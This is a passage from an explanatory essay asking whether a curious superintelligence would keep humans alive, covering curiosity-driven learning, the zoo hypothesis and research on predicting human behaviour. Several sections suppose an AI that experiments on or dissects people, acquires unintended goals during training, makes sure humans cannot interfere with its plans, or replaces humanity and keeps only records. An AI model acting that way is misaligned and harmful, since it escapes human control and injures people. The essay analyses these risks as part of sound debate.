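The problem occurs in practice. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), programs rewarded only for their own prediction errors learned to play many Atari games and got through more than 11 levels of Super Mario. But adding a noisy television to a maze drastically slowed learning, although some programs eventually reached the goal consistently. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) compared a program that sought novelty with one that pursued a goal.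 The novelty-seeker spent roughly two to four times as long in the room with the television, and continued to do so after it had found the goal.

These are small programs, and a superintelligence would know it was watching noise. But that would not deter it if it valued unpredictability for its own sake.

The same difference appears in mathematical models of minds whose only goal is to learn, which *AIXIjs* (2017) calls knowledge-seeking agents. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) discusses one version that seeks entropy, or unpredictability, and another that seeks information about how its environment works. Suppose each watches someone toss a coin that is equally likely to be fair or two-headed. The information-seeker can gain at most one bit, by finding out which kind of coin it is. After a single tail it knows the coin is fair and has nothing left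 to learn, but the entropy-seeker still gets one bit from every further toss, however many there are.

| What the mind observes | Reward for surprise | Reward for progress |
|---|---|---|
| Darkness | None | None |
| White noise | High, for ever | None |
| Humans, at first | High | High |
| Humans, once it has learned all it can | Depends on how unpredictable we remain | None |

Musk is right that humans would at first be more interesting than rocks, whether interest is measured by surprise or by progress. But television static would be more surprising than we are, and our advantage on progress would eventually disappear.

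Rewarding progress doesn't completely solve the problem, because luck can make a program seem to improve at predicting noise. In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) trained a second network to estimate how much error would remain once learning was complete. Their program's reward is its current error minus this estimate. The second network finishes learning well before the main model because it has the easier job of learning only how hard something is to predict. In a small simulated world that mixed learnable events with random ones, their program built a more accurate model in less time than programs that sought errors, novelty or rarely visited places.

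If a greater mind worked like this, it could lose interest in us long before it understood us. Suppose it wrongly predicts 30 per cent of our choices and estimates that it will never get below 28 per cent. It would expect to improve by only two percentage points, so our unpredictability alone would not be enough to keep it interested.

### Fruit flies and control groups

Alexander accepts that a curious AI might find us interesting, but he doesn't think this would make us safe. Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, he writes, and "this rarely ends well for the fruit flies". An AI might find human suffering more interesting than flourishing, or it might find both interesting and make half of humanity suffer while the other half flourished as a control group.

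Flourishing might also be interesting only for a while. Alexander says scientists have occasionally set up colonies of very contented rats to see what would happen, and once they knew, they went back to other experiments, such as timing how long rats struggle before they drown. This fits Schmidhuber's formula, since an observer earns no further reward from a happy colony that behaves as expected.

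Alexander also doubts that leaving society intact is an efficient way to study people. An AI could dissect a few thousand of us to learn the basic principles and then run simulations, perhaps with people as crude as the citizens in the game SimCity, who have little more than preferences about traffic. Its curiosity might also settle on the wrong part of us. If the way fingerprints form turned out to be the most complex thing about humans, it might grow a trillion fingers in vats and ignore our cooking.

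A curious mind might still want to know about humans. The fruit flies and the control group are reasons to doubt that it would need people in good condition, and the simulations are reasons to doubt that it would need living people at all. Musk's point about our future still holds if a simulation can't show how humanity would actually develop. But Alexander expects an AI to want only the general principles of intelligent life, and such an AI would not need our actual future.

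### Whether anyone could train the right kind of curiosity

Alexander also objects that xAI could not reliably make a curious AI even if curiosity were safe. Developers shape an AI through reinforcement learning, rewarding some behaviours and punishing others. Many different goals can lead to the same behaviour during training, and the developers can't tell which one the AI has acquired.

Suppose an AI passes every test of curiosity, uncovering lost Mayan cities in Guatemala and sending probes to Neptune's icy moons. It might be curious in the way its makers hoped, or it might want to know the position of every atom in the solar system. In the second case, it might eventually destroy the solar system, because then there would be nothing left there to learn. An AI that was curious only about things that already exist might forbid people to have children, because new people would complicate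 its task. An AI that measured interest by complexity might replace people with random noise.

Schmidhuber's formula avoids all three outcomes. The learner would earn nothing by emptying the solar system, because it would still have to compress its record of what used to be there, and an empty system is as boring as a dark room. Future people count if they are likely to show it new patterns, and noise earns no reward. But Alexander also suspects that most formal definitions of curiosity have some superstimulus, something dull to us that satisfies the definition better than anything we would call interesting. For compression progress, it might be a machine that produces endless easy puzzles, each with a new pattern. The learner would keep earning rewards until it understood how the machine generated the puzzles, which might take longer than understanding us.

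Even with a good formula, an AI rewarded according to it might still acquire some other goal that matched the formula during training. Alexander says this is no worse a problem for xAI than for anyone else trying to give an AI a goal. The objection affects only the chance of getting a truly curious mind, not Musk's claim about what such a mind would do, and Musk has already said that he is offering probabilities.

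But curiosity has a practical disadvantage as a goal. If an AI that follows orders tries being curious and starts cutting people up, its owner can tell it to stop. Alexander writes that its makers lose that control if they give it curiosity as its basic goal. He also suspects that getting this goal slightly wrong would be unusually bad, because an AI with almost the right kind of curiosity about people might well experiment on them.

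### Finding things out without being curious

Musk wants to build a curious AI, but others expect any superintelligence to be curious. They argue that a mind with no interest in anything new would miss crucial facts and fail at its other goals. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, another page of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a mind can investigate things without enjoying it. It can estimate the value of information and investigate whenever that value outweighs the effort required.

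The difficult cases are those where nobody can say in advance how the information would be useful. A person who notices an odd patch of soil may dig out of curiosity and find buried treasure. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI could learn from past cases how often odd things turn out to matter. It could investigate every strange squawk in the bathroom, but dig up discoloured soil only when digging took little effort.

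The same calculation could apply to us. Suppose a mind uses 2 units of resources a year to observe humanity. It isn't trying to answer a particular question, but when it has studied subjects about as complicated as we are, one year in a hundred has produced a finding that improved its later decisions by 300 units. A year of observation is then worth 300 ÷ 100 = 3 units on average, so the mind keeps watching. If such findings become half as common, a year is worth only 1.5 units, and it stops. It would also stop if it could get the same findings from a simulation using less than 2 units a year.

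A mind that valued knowledge only for making decisions might stop studying humans sooner than a curious mind would. But it might monitor us for longer, because it would have a reason to do so for as long as we might interfere with its plans, even after it had learned everything it could about human nature. Similarly, if its plans depended on a coin toss, it would want to see the result, although the toss would teach it nothing about coins. It could also end the need for monitoring by making sure that we could not interfere.

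Yudkowsky and Soares regard calculation as more efficient than human curiosity, which evolved long before science and is often misdirected. For centuries people were satisfied with the explanation that an angry Thor was throwing lightning bolts, and today the mathematics that actually explains lightning bores many students. Schmidhuber partly agrees. He writes that a sufficiently general problem-solver would discover curiosity for itself wherever it helped. But he recommends building it in, because real machines have limited computing power and external rewards are often rare, so leaving them to discover it could waste a huge amount of time.

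Some theoretical evidence suggests that calculation can go wrong. *AIXIjs* describes a theorem showing that an idealised reward-maximising agent can start with beliefs so misleading that it never takes the actions that would correct them. A mind that began convinced that humans were dangerous and had nothing to teach it might never look closely enough to discover its mistake. An agent that seeks knowledge for its own sake explores more and learns its environment more effectively. But the theorem depends on specially chosen starting beliefs, so it does not show that a superintelligence would need curiosity in practice.

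The argument about calculation is therefore a good reply to the claim that intelligence guarantees curiosity, but a weaker one to Musk, who wants to build curiosity in deliberately. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that language models may come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did, and they call calculation the most likely outcome, not a guaranteed one. They add that an AI with a basic drive to explore might replace that drive with something more efficient. That is plausible if the AI regards the drive only as a tool. But they also argue that an AI that wants to fill the universe with titanium cubes would refuse to become one that wants happiness, because the change would lead to fewer cubes. By the same reasoning, an AI that wanted to understand the universe for its own sake would refuse to give up that goal.

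### Whether a greater mind would get bored

Yudkowsky and Soares treat boredom in the same way. Humans try new things partly because repetition bores them, but a mind could get the same benefit without boredom by calculating how long to explore its options before settling on the best one. They imagine a superintelligence that wants only tasty cheesecake and has a billion galaxies to make it from. It might spend its first million years using up one galaxy to try every plausible kind, never the same one twice. Once further improvements became too small to matter, it would turn the other galaxies into copies of the best cheesecake and eat those until the end of time. It would understand that a human would find this boring but would not care.

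People who hope that a greater mind would keep us for our novelty usually assume that it could get bored. But if Schmidhuber is right about how interest works, boredom would also make it turn from us to something else. A mind that never got bored might watch humans forever, if that was what it wanted most, or it might equally settle on one especially satisfying century of human life and replay it.

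## The case that an advanced civilisation would value our separate history

An advanced civilisation might value ours for having developed without its help, even if it otherwise lost interest in us once it had learned the patterns we follow. A civilisation that had learned everything from it could not offer ideas or evidence from outside its own tradition. Several writers have used this to explain why aliens, if they exist, have not contacted us. Visitors would teach us what they already know, and we would then produce little that they could not have produced themselves.

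Humans could offer advice, labour or company only through contact, but contact would end the independence of our history. A civilisation that valued that independence would therefore have a reason not to contact us.

### Tsiolkovsky and the late planets

Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the Russian pioneer of spaceflight theory, had this idea in the 1930s. Finney, Lytkin and Finney (2000) point out in *Tsiolkovsky and extraterrestrial intelligence* that he anticipated both the physicist Enrico Fermi's question, "Where is everybody?", and the answers that other scientists gave in the 1970s.

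Tsiolkovsky wrote *The Cosmic Philosophy* in May 1935, shortly before his death, and a Soviet magazine first printed it in 1981. He argued that because suns differ in age by billions of years, the inhabitants of some planets must be far ahead of us. In his account, they remember the pain of their own evolution and want to spare other planets the same. When they find a world of primitive animals, they destroy the animals as painlessly as they can and settle their own perfected kind there. He thought this was merciful because it replaced millions of years of suffering with happy lives.

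To explain why nobody had done this to Earth, he argued that even a perfected universe partly declines and needs replenishing. The advanced planets may be ahead only because they are older, and a planet that starts late may bear "better fruits". He thought advanced civilisations therefore leave alone a few planets that promise extraordinary results, including Earth. *Tsiolkovsky, Russian Cosmism and Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (Lytkin, Finney and Alepko, 1995) describes this as the hope that humans will add a "new and wonderful stream of life" to galactic civilisation.

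Tsiolkovsky's aliens spare us for what we may produce, so they would presumably stop protecting a planet that no longer looked promising. They also don't relieve our suffering, because what Earth produces depends on leaving it to its own development and "inevitable torment". Tsiolkovsky consoles himself that our pain is imperceptible in the happiness of the whole cosmos.

Two years earlier he had explained the same silence without assuming we had anything to offer. In *Planets are inhabited by living creatures* (1933), he wrote that news of alien life might set off massacres, and that we might treat visitors as rivals for the Earth and destroy ourselves in a one-sided fight. He expected them to come once the average level of humankind had risen far enough. The silence fits both essays equally well, so we can't use it to tell whether anyone is waiting for our contribution or only for us to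 behave better.

### The zoo and the galaxy's store of knowledge

The astronomer John Ball named the zoo hypothesis in a 1973 paper in the journal *Icarus*. He assumed that life arises wherever it can and that there are many such places, so he needed to explain why we have no dealings with it. *The Zoo Hypothesis as Thought Experiment* (Nielsen, 2015) quotes his conclusion that aliens "have set aside the area in which we live as a zoo". Ball adds that we will never find them, because they don't want us to and have the technology to prevent it.

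That prediction makes the hypothesis very hard to test, since a failed search is equally consistent with an empty galaxy. *A direct communication proposal to test the Zoo Hypothesis* (2015) takes up the older suggestion that the watchers may be waiting for us to speak first and might reply to a message addressed to them, though we would learn very little if nobody answered.

Ball's hypothesis doesn't depend on our being useful. People set aside wilderness for research, pleasure and sometimes out of respect for what lives there. He also considered a "laboratory" version, in which aliens experiment on us, and called it morbid and grotesque. In that version the aliens would get something from us, but we could be much worse off.

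Thomas Kuiper and Mark Morris, in *Searching for Extraterrestrial Civilizations* (1977), suggested that an advanced civilisation might avoid open contact with us because of what we could contribute. They reasoned that nuclear fusion could drive ships at a tenth of the speed of light, fast enough to cross the galaxy's hundred thousand light years in about a million years. That is a short time compared with the galaxy's age of more than ten billion years, so they concluded that the galaxy is either essentially empty of technological civilisations or extensively colonised. If it is colonised, somebody nearby must have a reason to avoid open contact. They suggested that a young civilisation contacted too early would absorb the knowledge the galaxy already has instead of adding to it.

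Contact could do this simply by discouraging research, because few people would spend thirty years on a problem whose answer might arrive by radio. *Theology and Metaphysics in Sombre, Scientific Times* (2018) suggests that contact might also dissolve a people's values and beliefs if they had to acknowledge the other civilisation's overwhelming scientific and technological superiority. In the paper's scenario, the aliens watch us with "quasi-ethnological interest" and see no advantage in an exchange.

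But some kinds of contact would do much less damage. *Xenology*, a survey of scientific thinking about alien life, reports the physicist Gerard O'Neill's idea of the most harmless message, a lighthouse flash that carries just enough information to show that an intelligence made it. Our mathematics, music and law could still develop separately afterwards. *Xenology* also describes the von Hoerner feedback effect, the hypothesis that merely knowing another culture has lasted a very long time may help others to last. A civilisation waiting for our contribution would want us to survive long enough to make it, so it would have some reason to send the flash.

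Everything we made before the visitors arrived would also still be independent of them after contact. If they only wanted to know how humans had lived up to now, they could introduce themselves as soon as they had copied our libraries. Staying silent benefits them only if they expect something worth having from our future, as Tsiolkovsky, Kuiper and Morris all supposed.

### Whether every civilisation would have to comply

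Michael Hart argued in 1975 that there are no other civilisations in the galaxy, because any others would have colonised the Earth. He objected to Ball's hypothesis on the grounds that not every society could be expected to keep the rule of leaving us alone. *Interstellar Contact in an Evolving Universe*, a paper from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, traces the dispute. Hart's objection gets stronger as the number of civilisations rises. If each had a 99 per cent chance of leaving us alone, independently of the rest, the chance that all of them did would be about 37 per cent for a hundred civilisations (0.99^100) and about one in 23,000 for a thousand.

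Kuiper and Morris answered that only the civilisation that effectively controls our part of the galaxy has to keep the rule, presumably because it can keep the others out. A critic named Singer accepted this as a serious challenge to Hart, but doubted that one civilisation would keep the same rule for perhaps a billion years.

Singer's doubt is hard to dismiss. Because news takes so long to cross the galaxy, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory paper treats 100,000 years as the shortest meaningful interval in the life of a galactic community. A billion years contains 10,000 of these intervals. If the rule had a one in 10,000 chance of breaking down in each interval, it would have about a 37 per cent chance of lasting the full billion years. If the chance were one in 1,000, the rule would almost certainly have failed by now. Kuiper and Morris's argument doesn't require thousands of civilisations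 to agree, but it still requires one to be extraordinarily consistent.

In *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony*, Forgan (2011) similarly argued that the hypothesis requires an early, long-lived civilisation to gain total control of the galaxy, which he considered improbable. He left open how often several separate powers would form instead. Kuiper and Morris's argument allows for several powers, since only the one around us has to keep the rule. They had also already suggested that advanced civilisations might code their messages in ways we would not recognise.

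Kuiper and Morris also offered the less flattering explanation that the aliens are ignoring us because they have no reason to want formal contact. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory paper compares us to an isolated Amazon tribe that learns of our technological society. To make contact, the tribe would have to walk through the jungle to the nearest outpost, where it might be met with indifference. If that is our position, the silence is a sign that we have little to offer.

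*Oumuamua Is Not a Probe Sent to our Solar System* (2021) objects that the zoo hypothesis treats humans as central. It argues that aliens would have had eons in which to come and study life here, with no reason to hide from "microbes, dinosaurs, fish, and trees", so they should have settled openly long before there was any culture to spoil. Someone who valued separate histories could answer that open settlement would have changed the course of evolution too. But the aliens would then have had to protect Earth for hundreds of millions of years without knowing that anything like us would appear. They must also have protected a great many planets where no culture developed, which would be a lot of effort for a few independent cultures.

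The zoo hypothesis still has defenders because the alternatives have difficulties too. Ian Crawford and Dirk Schulze-Makuch ask in the title of a *Nature Astronomy* paper whether the apparent absence of aliens is down to "the zoo hypothesis or nothing". Centauri Dreams' *Can the ‘Zoo Hypothesis’ Be Saved?* (2024) discusses the paper. A reader who finds it incredible that we are alone will give the hypothesis more credit than its own evidence supports, but even that reader has no grounds for thinking that the aliens watching us want our ideas in particular.

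### Smart's case for variety

In his transcension hypothesis, published in *Acta Astronautica* in 2012, the futurist John Smart proposed that advanced civilisations move into ever smaller, denser and more efficient forms of computing rather than spreading outwards. They end up in conditions like those of a black hole, where he speculated that they might eventually merge. Each civilisation would then gain from the others having developed differently. A message between distant stars is in practice one-way, and would make the civilisations that received it develop more alike. Smart therefore expected advanced civilisations to arrive separately at an ethical rule against sending messages or probes.

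This answers Hart without a galactic treaty or a police force, because keeping the rule becomes a normal part of a civilisation's development. But it requires civilisations to be alike enough that nearly all of them end in the same place with the same rule, yet different enough that their differences are worth protecting. Smart compares them to identical twins, who share a plan of development but differ in many details. The idea is coherent, but nobody has shown that a mind could survive in a black hole, let alone merge with another mind there, and without the merger nobody would benefit from the variety.

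### How much one more history teaches

The value of an independent history depends on how many others the greater mind already knows. Suppose it wants to estimate what share of civilisations attack strangers. With no evidence yet, it treats every share from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. It then learns whether each civilisation it knows attacks strangers. After *n* independent cases, the typical error in its estimate (the square root of the average squared error) is √(1 / (6(*n* + 2))).

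| Histories known before ours | Typical error before, in percentage points | Typical error after adding ours | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.9 | 23.6 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 23.6 | 20.4 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 11.8 | 11.3 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.29 | 1.29 | 0.0006 |

Our history would be a considerable help to a civilisation that knows only its own past, but almost worthless for this purpose if that civilisation already knew a thousand others.

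Our separate history might still be worth something for being unusual. A rule that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, estimates the chance that the next case will be of a kind never seen before. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of cases. If 50 of a thousand known civilisations were each the only one of their kind, the next would have about a 5 per cent chance of being a new kind. That would be a reason to look at every new civilisation, but not to keep watching one that turned out to be ordinary.

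This weakens Ball's version. He assumed that life is common, but the more common civilisations are, the less they would learn from ours and the more of them would have to follow the rule. This is less of a problem for Kuiper and Morris, because a single civilisation could have colonised the whole galaxy. Its million inhabited planets would share one origin and much of their history, so they would be far fewer than a million independent cases. Our history is therefore most valuable if civilisations rarely arise and one of them got here long before us.

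### A machine that studies its makers

A superintelligence built on Earth might want to study humans for a related reason. If it expects to spread through space, aliens may eventually become its greatest threat, and it would want some idea of what they will be like. With no aliens to examine, it could study how intelligence arose here. Defenders of this argument say it applies to many kinds of machines, including one that only wants to make as many gold atoms as possible, because it would still have to protect its gold. They don't claim that every superintelligence would reason this way.

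On this argument, the machine has a practical reason to be interested in us, even if it feels no curiosity or affection. But a machine that people built, unlike an alien civilisation, has human history as part of its own past. That history is its only example of how a technological civilisation begins, so studying it more closely would add detail but not a second example.

When estimating an average, *m* cases with correlation *r* between each pair give as much information as *m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent cases. Suppose that human societies have a correlation of 0.5 in the respects that matter for predicting aliens, since they share one biology and one planet. A thousand societies would then be equivalent to just under two independent cases, and adding more would never bring the total above two. The figure of 0.5 is only an illustration, but any correlation above zero sets a limit.

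Critics similarly argue that as the machine puts more resources into predicting aliens, each extra unit produces fewer insights, and even fewer that it can act on. They expect the whole project to take up a tiny part of an interstellar civilisation's resources. That could still be enough for us, since the galaxy has at least a hundred billion stars and humanity could live comfortably around one of them. The more important question is whether supporting living people would be the best use of the research budget.

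The machine could use the same resources in several other ways. It could study the history of AI systems, which would exist anyway and could be far more varied than people. If machines usually replace the species that build them, the aliens it meets will probably be machines too, and AI systems would then be a better guide to them than humans. It could create new life forms to test particular hypotheses, which it can't do by reading history. It could also study how intelligence evolves in other animals, or raise or simulate small groups of humans under many different conditions, whereas real history happened only once.

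Defenders reply that our history could not be replaced if lost, and that studying other animals would miss the most interesting part of the story, from the first humans to the first machines. A cautious machine would not throw away a clue to its biggest threat. This is a good reason to keep a record, but the machine would need living people only if they kept supplying evidence that the record lacked. Critics suggest that one generation of observation would be more than enough, while a defender has suggested that the subject might last for billions of years. Even then, studying us would have to be worth more than the other uses of the same resources.

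The civilisation would also need us less after it met its first aliens, because it could then study them directly.

The people under study might have bad lives even if the argument succeeded. A machine studying how civilisations develop without interference has to let plagues and wars happen, and most people in history were poor and died young. The same applies if the subjects are simulations. Tsiolkovsky's watchers had similar reasons for leaving us to suffer, although they at least hoped we would turn out well.

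### Records for sale

Other civilisations might want our history even if the machine that replaced us did not. In the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares tell the most plausible story they know in which humanity goes on living after superintelligence. In it, an AI keeps records of the humans who once lived and sends out probes to harvest every star it can reach. Far away, the probes meet aliens defended by their own superintelligence, so the AI can't simply take what they have. Some of the aliens buy a copy of the records and run digital copies of humans for their own purposes.

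The AI would have a reason to record us for such a sale even if it thought a buyer unlikely. It couldn't record us properly after we were gone, and it could copy a single record for any number of buyers. An alien civilisation might pay well for our history if it knew few others, but might not want it if it already knew thousands. The buyer would also have to worry about forgery, since a superintelligence could invent a convincing history of a planet that never existed.

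None of this requires the AI to keep the original humans alive. If it did, they would produce new history, but that history would no longer be independent, because the AI would control their world. For a buyer who wanted to know how humans developed on their own, the record could end on the day the AI took over. The AI could extend the independent part only by hiding from the people it kept. Earth would then be Ball's zoo, except that humans would have built the keeper.

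The recorded humans would live again only if a buyer chose to run them, and how well they lived would depend on what the buyer wanted them for. Yudkowsky and Soares remark that the digitised humans in the alien zoo could debate whether "everyone died" was technically true, but they do not consider the outcome a happy ending.

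## How predictable human behaviour is

A record of humanity covers only what people did before it was made. To know what they would do afterwards, a greater mind would have to keep watching them or predict them. If it could predict them well enough, it would lose little by removing them. How well anyone can predict people depends on whether the target is the average behaviour of a group, one person's next choice, how someone's life turns out, or the course of a whole society.

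Average behaviour is easier to predict than individual behaviour because individual surprises mostly cancel out. Suppose a million people each have an independent 70 per cent chance of voting. A forecaster who knows only that can't expect to be right about particular people more than 70 per cent of the time, but turnout will very probably be within a tenth of a percentage point of 70 per cent.

The surprises stop cancelling out when people influence one another. If the decisions of any two voters had a correlation of only 0.01, the typical error in the turnout forecast would be about 4.6 percentage points, a hundred times larger than if voters decided independently. Adding more voters would hardly reduce it.

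### Where people go

The most quoted figure for human predictability, 93 per cent, comes from an analysis published in 2010 of three months of mobile-phone company records for 45,000 people. The records showed which tower handled each call, which places the caller within an area of about three square kilometres. For a typical person, the records gave no location for about 70 per cent of the hours, so the researchers had to extrapolate.

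They measured each person's entropy, which here means the average number of bits of new information in learning where the person was in the next hour. Someone moving at random among 64 places would have an entropy of 6 bits. The typical person's entropy was only about 0.8 bits. A theorem called Fano's inequality turns entropy into a ceiling on accuracy. If a person with entropy *S* moves among *N* places, no predictor can be right more often than the value of Π that solves

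*S* = *H*(Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(*N* − 1)

where *H*(Π) = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π). For 0.8 bits and 64 places, Π is about 93 per cent. The ceiling was much the same for people who regularly ranged over ten kilometres and for people who ranged over hundreds, as *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) explains in its review of the method.

The best possible predictor, using only people's past locations, could predict their movements with an estimated 93 per cent accuracy, but nobody had achieved this. Guessing the place where a person is usually found at that hour of the week would be right about 70 per cent of the time.

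Later work made the figure less impressive. *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility* (2016) argues that it depends on how finely researchers divide space and time, and that it largely reflects people staying where they are. Suppose a woman spends eight hours in each place she goes. A program that always guesses she hasn't moved is right seven times out of eight if it guesses every hour, and 31 times out of 32 if it guesses every quarter of an hour. Guessing more often raises its score, but it never predicts a journey. People also visit new places, which a program that chooses only from past locations can't predict. *Understanding predictability and exploration in human mobility* used precise location data from more than 400 people and found that such visits are a key limit on accuracy.

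Other errors make people look less predictable than they are. The usual method of estimating entropy tends to overestimate it when the records are short, according to *Ineffectiveness of Dictionary Coding to Infer Predictability Limits of Human Mobility* (2018). So 93 per cent is a reasonable estimate for one way of dividing up the map and the day, but not a general measure of how predictable people are.

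### What 93 per cent would leave over

Even if a greater mind could predict people's choices between two options with 93 per cent accuracy, it would still learn something by watching. If it is 93 per cent sure each time, seeing the choice gives it an average of *H*(0.93), or about 0.37 bits. That is more than a third of the one bit it would get from a coin toss it couldn't predict.

But the mind may learn less than that from watching, even with the same success rate. If it is certain about 86 per cent of the choices and has no idea about the other 14 per cent, it will guess half of the uncertain ones correctly and again be right 93 per cent of the time. Watching then gives it only 0.14 bits per choice on average. So 0.37 bits is the most the mind can learn on average from watching a two-way choice at this level of accuracy, if it judges its own confidence correctly.

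### The next choice in an experiment

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tested how well a language model called Centaur could predict people's individual choices. They made Centaur by further training Llama, Meta's open language model, on 10.7 million choices that 60,092 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. They wrote out each experiment as text, recording, for example, which of two slot machines a participant picked and what it paid. They kept a tenth of the participants out of the training data and measured how much probability Centaur gave to each of these people's choices, given a record of everything that person had done so far.

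The score is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made, so a lower score is better. Centaur scored 0.44, the original Llama 0.58, and the specialised models that psychologists had built for particular tasks 0.56. A score of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 64 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for the specialised models. Centaur beat those models in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues could compare them, but its predictions were still often uncertain.

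It also did fairly well on experiments unlike those in its training. On a game with three slot machines, it scored 0.42 (lower is better), while a specialised model fitted to a two-machine game scored 0.98. On logical reasoning, which had been deliberately left out of its training, it scored 1.65. Llama scored 1.92, but even 1.65 means that it typically assigned a probability of only 19 per cent to people's actual responses.

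Much of this success may come from people's habit of repeating or alternating their choices. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* reports that Centaur beat the specialised models even when the text left out the task, but did worse than them on other tasks when the text left out the person's earlier choices. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2026) took the four tasks on which Centaur had done best and replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time. A model that followed instructions would have predicted only J. Centaur did not, and it still beat the specialised models on all four tasks. On two of them, it beat those models even when given only the list of choices. But it did better with the original text, so it also used the task to some extent.

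A model can also predict a person one step at a time without being able to act like that person. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, explain this with a game in which one slot machine pays out 80 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent, and the two swap after 50 turns. A program that expects players to repeat their last choice will be right on most turns. But if it plays by itself, it keeps choosing the same machine after the swap, whereas a person would notice and switch.

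Centaur had a milder form of this problem. When Namazova and colleagues let it play alone, feeding its own choices back to it, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs not at all. They also tried a game in which people explore more when they have more turns left. Centaur predicted human players' choices about as well as a specialised model, but it did not show the human pattern when it played alone. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur averaged 54.1 points in this game, close to people's 52.8. Both findings can be true because players can reach similar scores in different ways.

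A simulation could not replace us if it needed our actual last choice to predict the next one, because we would have to keep making choices. However, Centaur is a lightly fine-tuned language model from 2024, so its failure to simulate people is weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do.

Other critics object to calling Centaur a model of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it proposes no mechanisms of thought, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) offers a way to measure how far a model reproduces human answers without obeying the constraints that psychological theories place on human thinking. A curious civilisation that could predict our choices would still want to explain them, though one that only wanted forecasts might not.

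### Copies of particular people

Centaur predicted people's behaviour using only what they had done in the experiment, because its training data left out their ages, personalities and backgrounds. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried to copy individuals. They interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, then gave a language model each transcript and had it answer surveys as that person would.

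On questions from the General Social Survey, the copies matched people's answers about 69 per cent of the time. When the same people took the survey again two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers only about 81 per cent of the time. The usual summary, that the copies were 85 per cent accurate, comes from dividing the first figure by the second. This is a fair measure of how close the copies came to the best anyone could expect, but it doesn't make the remaining answers any easier to predict. Some of people's inconsistency may come from moods or passing thoughts that no interview would reveal.

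Researchers now often call such copies digital twins. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, Peng, Toubia and colleagues (2025) tested them much more broadly, using 19 studies and 164 outcomes. The average correlation between the twins' answers and those of the people they copied was only about 0.2, which means that a twin's answer accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation between people. The twins' answers also varied less than people's did. Giving a twin more information about the person it copied helped it to distinguish that person from others, but did little to help it give the exact answer.

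These results conflict less than they appear to. If 80 per cent of people answer yes to a question, a twin that always answers yes will match 80 per cent of them, but it won't identify any of the people who say no. A high match rate can therefore come mostly from information about what people in general think.

### How lives turn out

Life outcomes are even harder to predict. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for American families with a 15-year-old child, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The teams had thousands of facts about each family, collected from the child's birth to age nine. The organisers kept some of the families' outcomes secret and used them to score the entries.

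The usual score was *R*², the fraction by which a prediction reduces squared error compared with guessing the average for everyone. It ranges from 0 for guessing the average to 1 for a perfect prediction. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) reported in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* that the best entries scored only about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other outcomes, little better than a simple model that used four facts about each family.

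Scoring the predictions by the percentage that were correct would have hidden this failure. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* reports that 6 per cent of families in the teams' training data had been evicted. Anyone who predicted that no family would be evicted would have been right about 94 per cent of those families, but would have missed every family that was. The paper also warns that *R*² is hard to compare between outcomes because some are much rarer than others.

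*The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023) divides prediction error into irreducible error and learning error. Suppose that a hundred families look identical in the data, and that a parent loses a job in 20 of them. The best prediction for each family is a 20 per cent chance of job loss. The average squared error of that prediction is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, which is irreducible because no algorithm can do better with the same data. An algorithm that predicts 30 per cent has an average squared error of 0.17. The extra 0.01 is learning error, which a better algorithm or data on more families could remove.

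A superintelligence would be very good at removing learning error, but irreducible error would remain if it had the same facts about each family as the 160 teams. Some causes of a child's outcomes, such as a car accident at age twelve, may not have happened yet when the researchers collected those facts. To find out what else the data had missed, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 families from a long-running study.

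The word "irreducible" can be misleading here, because it describes a set of facts and not the people themselves. Yan and Rahal (2024) make this objection in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, adding that life trajectories "may be trivial to predict in the future". They don't prove that this will happen, but the objection is sound. A greater mind could read people's messages, scan their brains, and talk to their neighbours. The Challenge shows that an ordinary social survey leaves most of a life unexplained, but it gives us little idea how much would remain unexplained with this extra information.

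### Societies and chaos

Nobody has run a comparable test on whole societies, because nobody can rerun a society's history. Societies are probably hard to predict, because people copy each other, as they do with hit songs, so their unpredictable choices don't cancel out. A few people can also change what happens to everyone else.

A further reason is chaos, in which tiny differences at the start grow until they dominate the result. Suppose that each collision in a game of billiards multiplies an error in a ball's position by ten, and that the first measurement is wrong by a millionth of the ball's width. After six collisions the error is as wide as the ball. Measuring a thousand times more accurately lets you predict only three more collisions. According to a calculation by the physicist Michael Berry, cited in Tom Dekan's essay *AI Needs Us?*, you would have to allow for the gravitational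 pull of a person standing by the table to predict the ninth collision, and for every elementary particle in the universe to predict the 56th.

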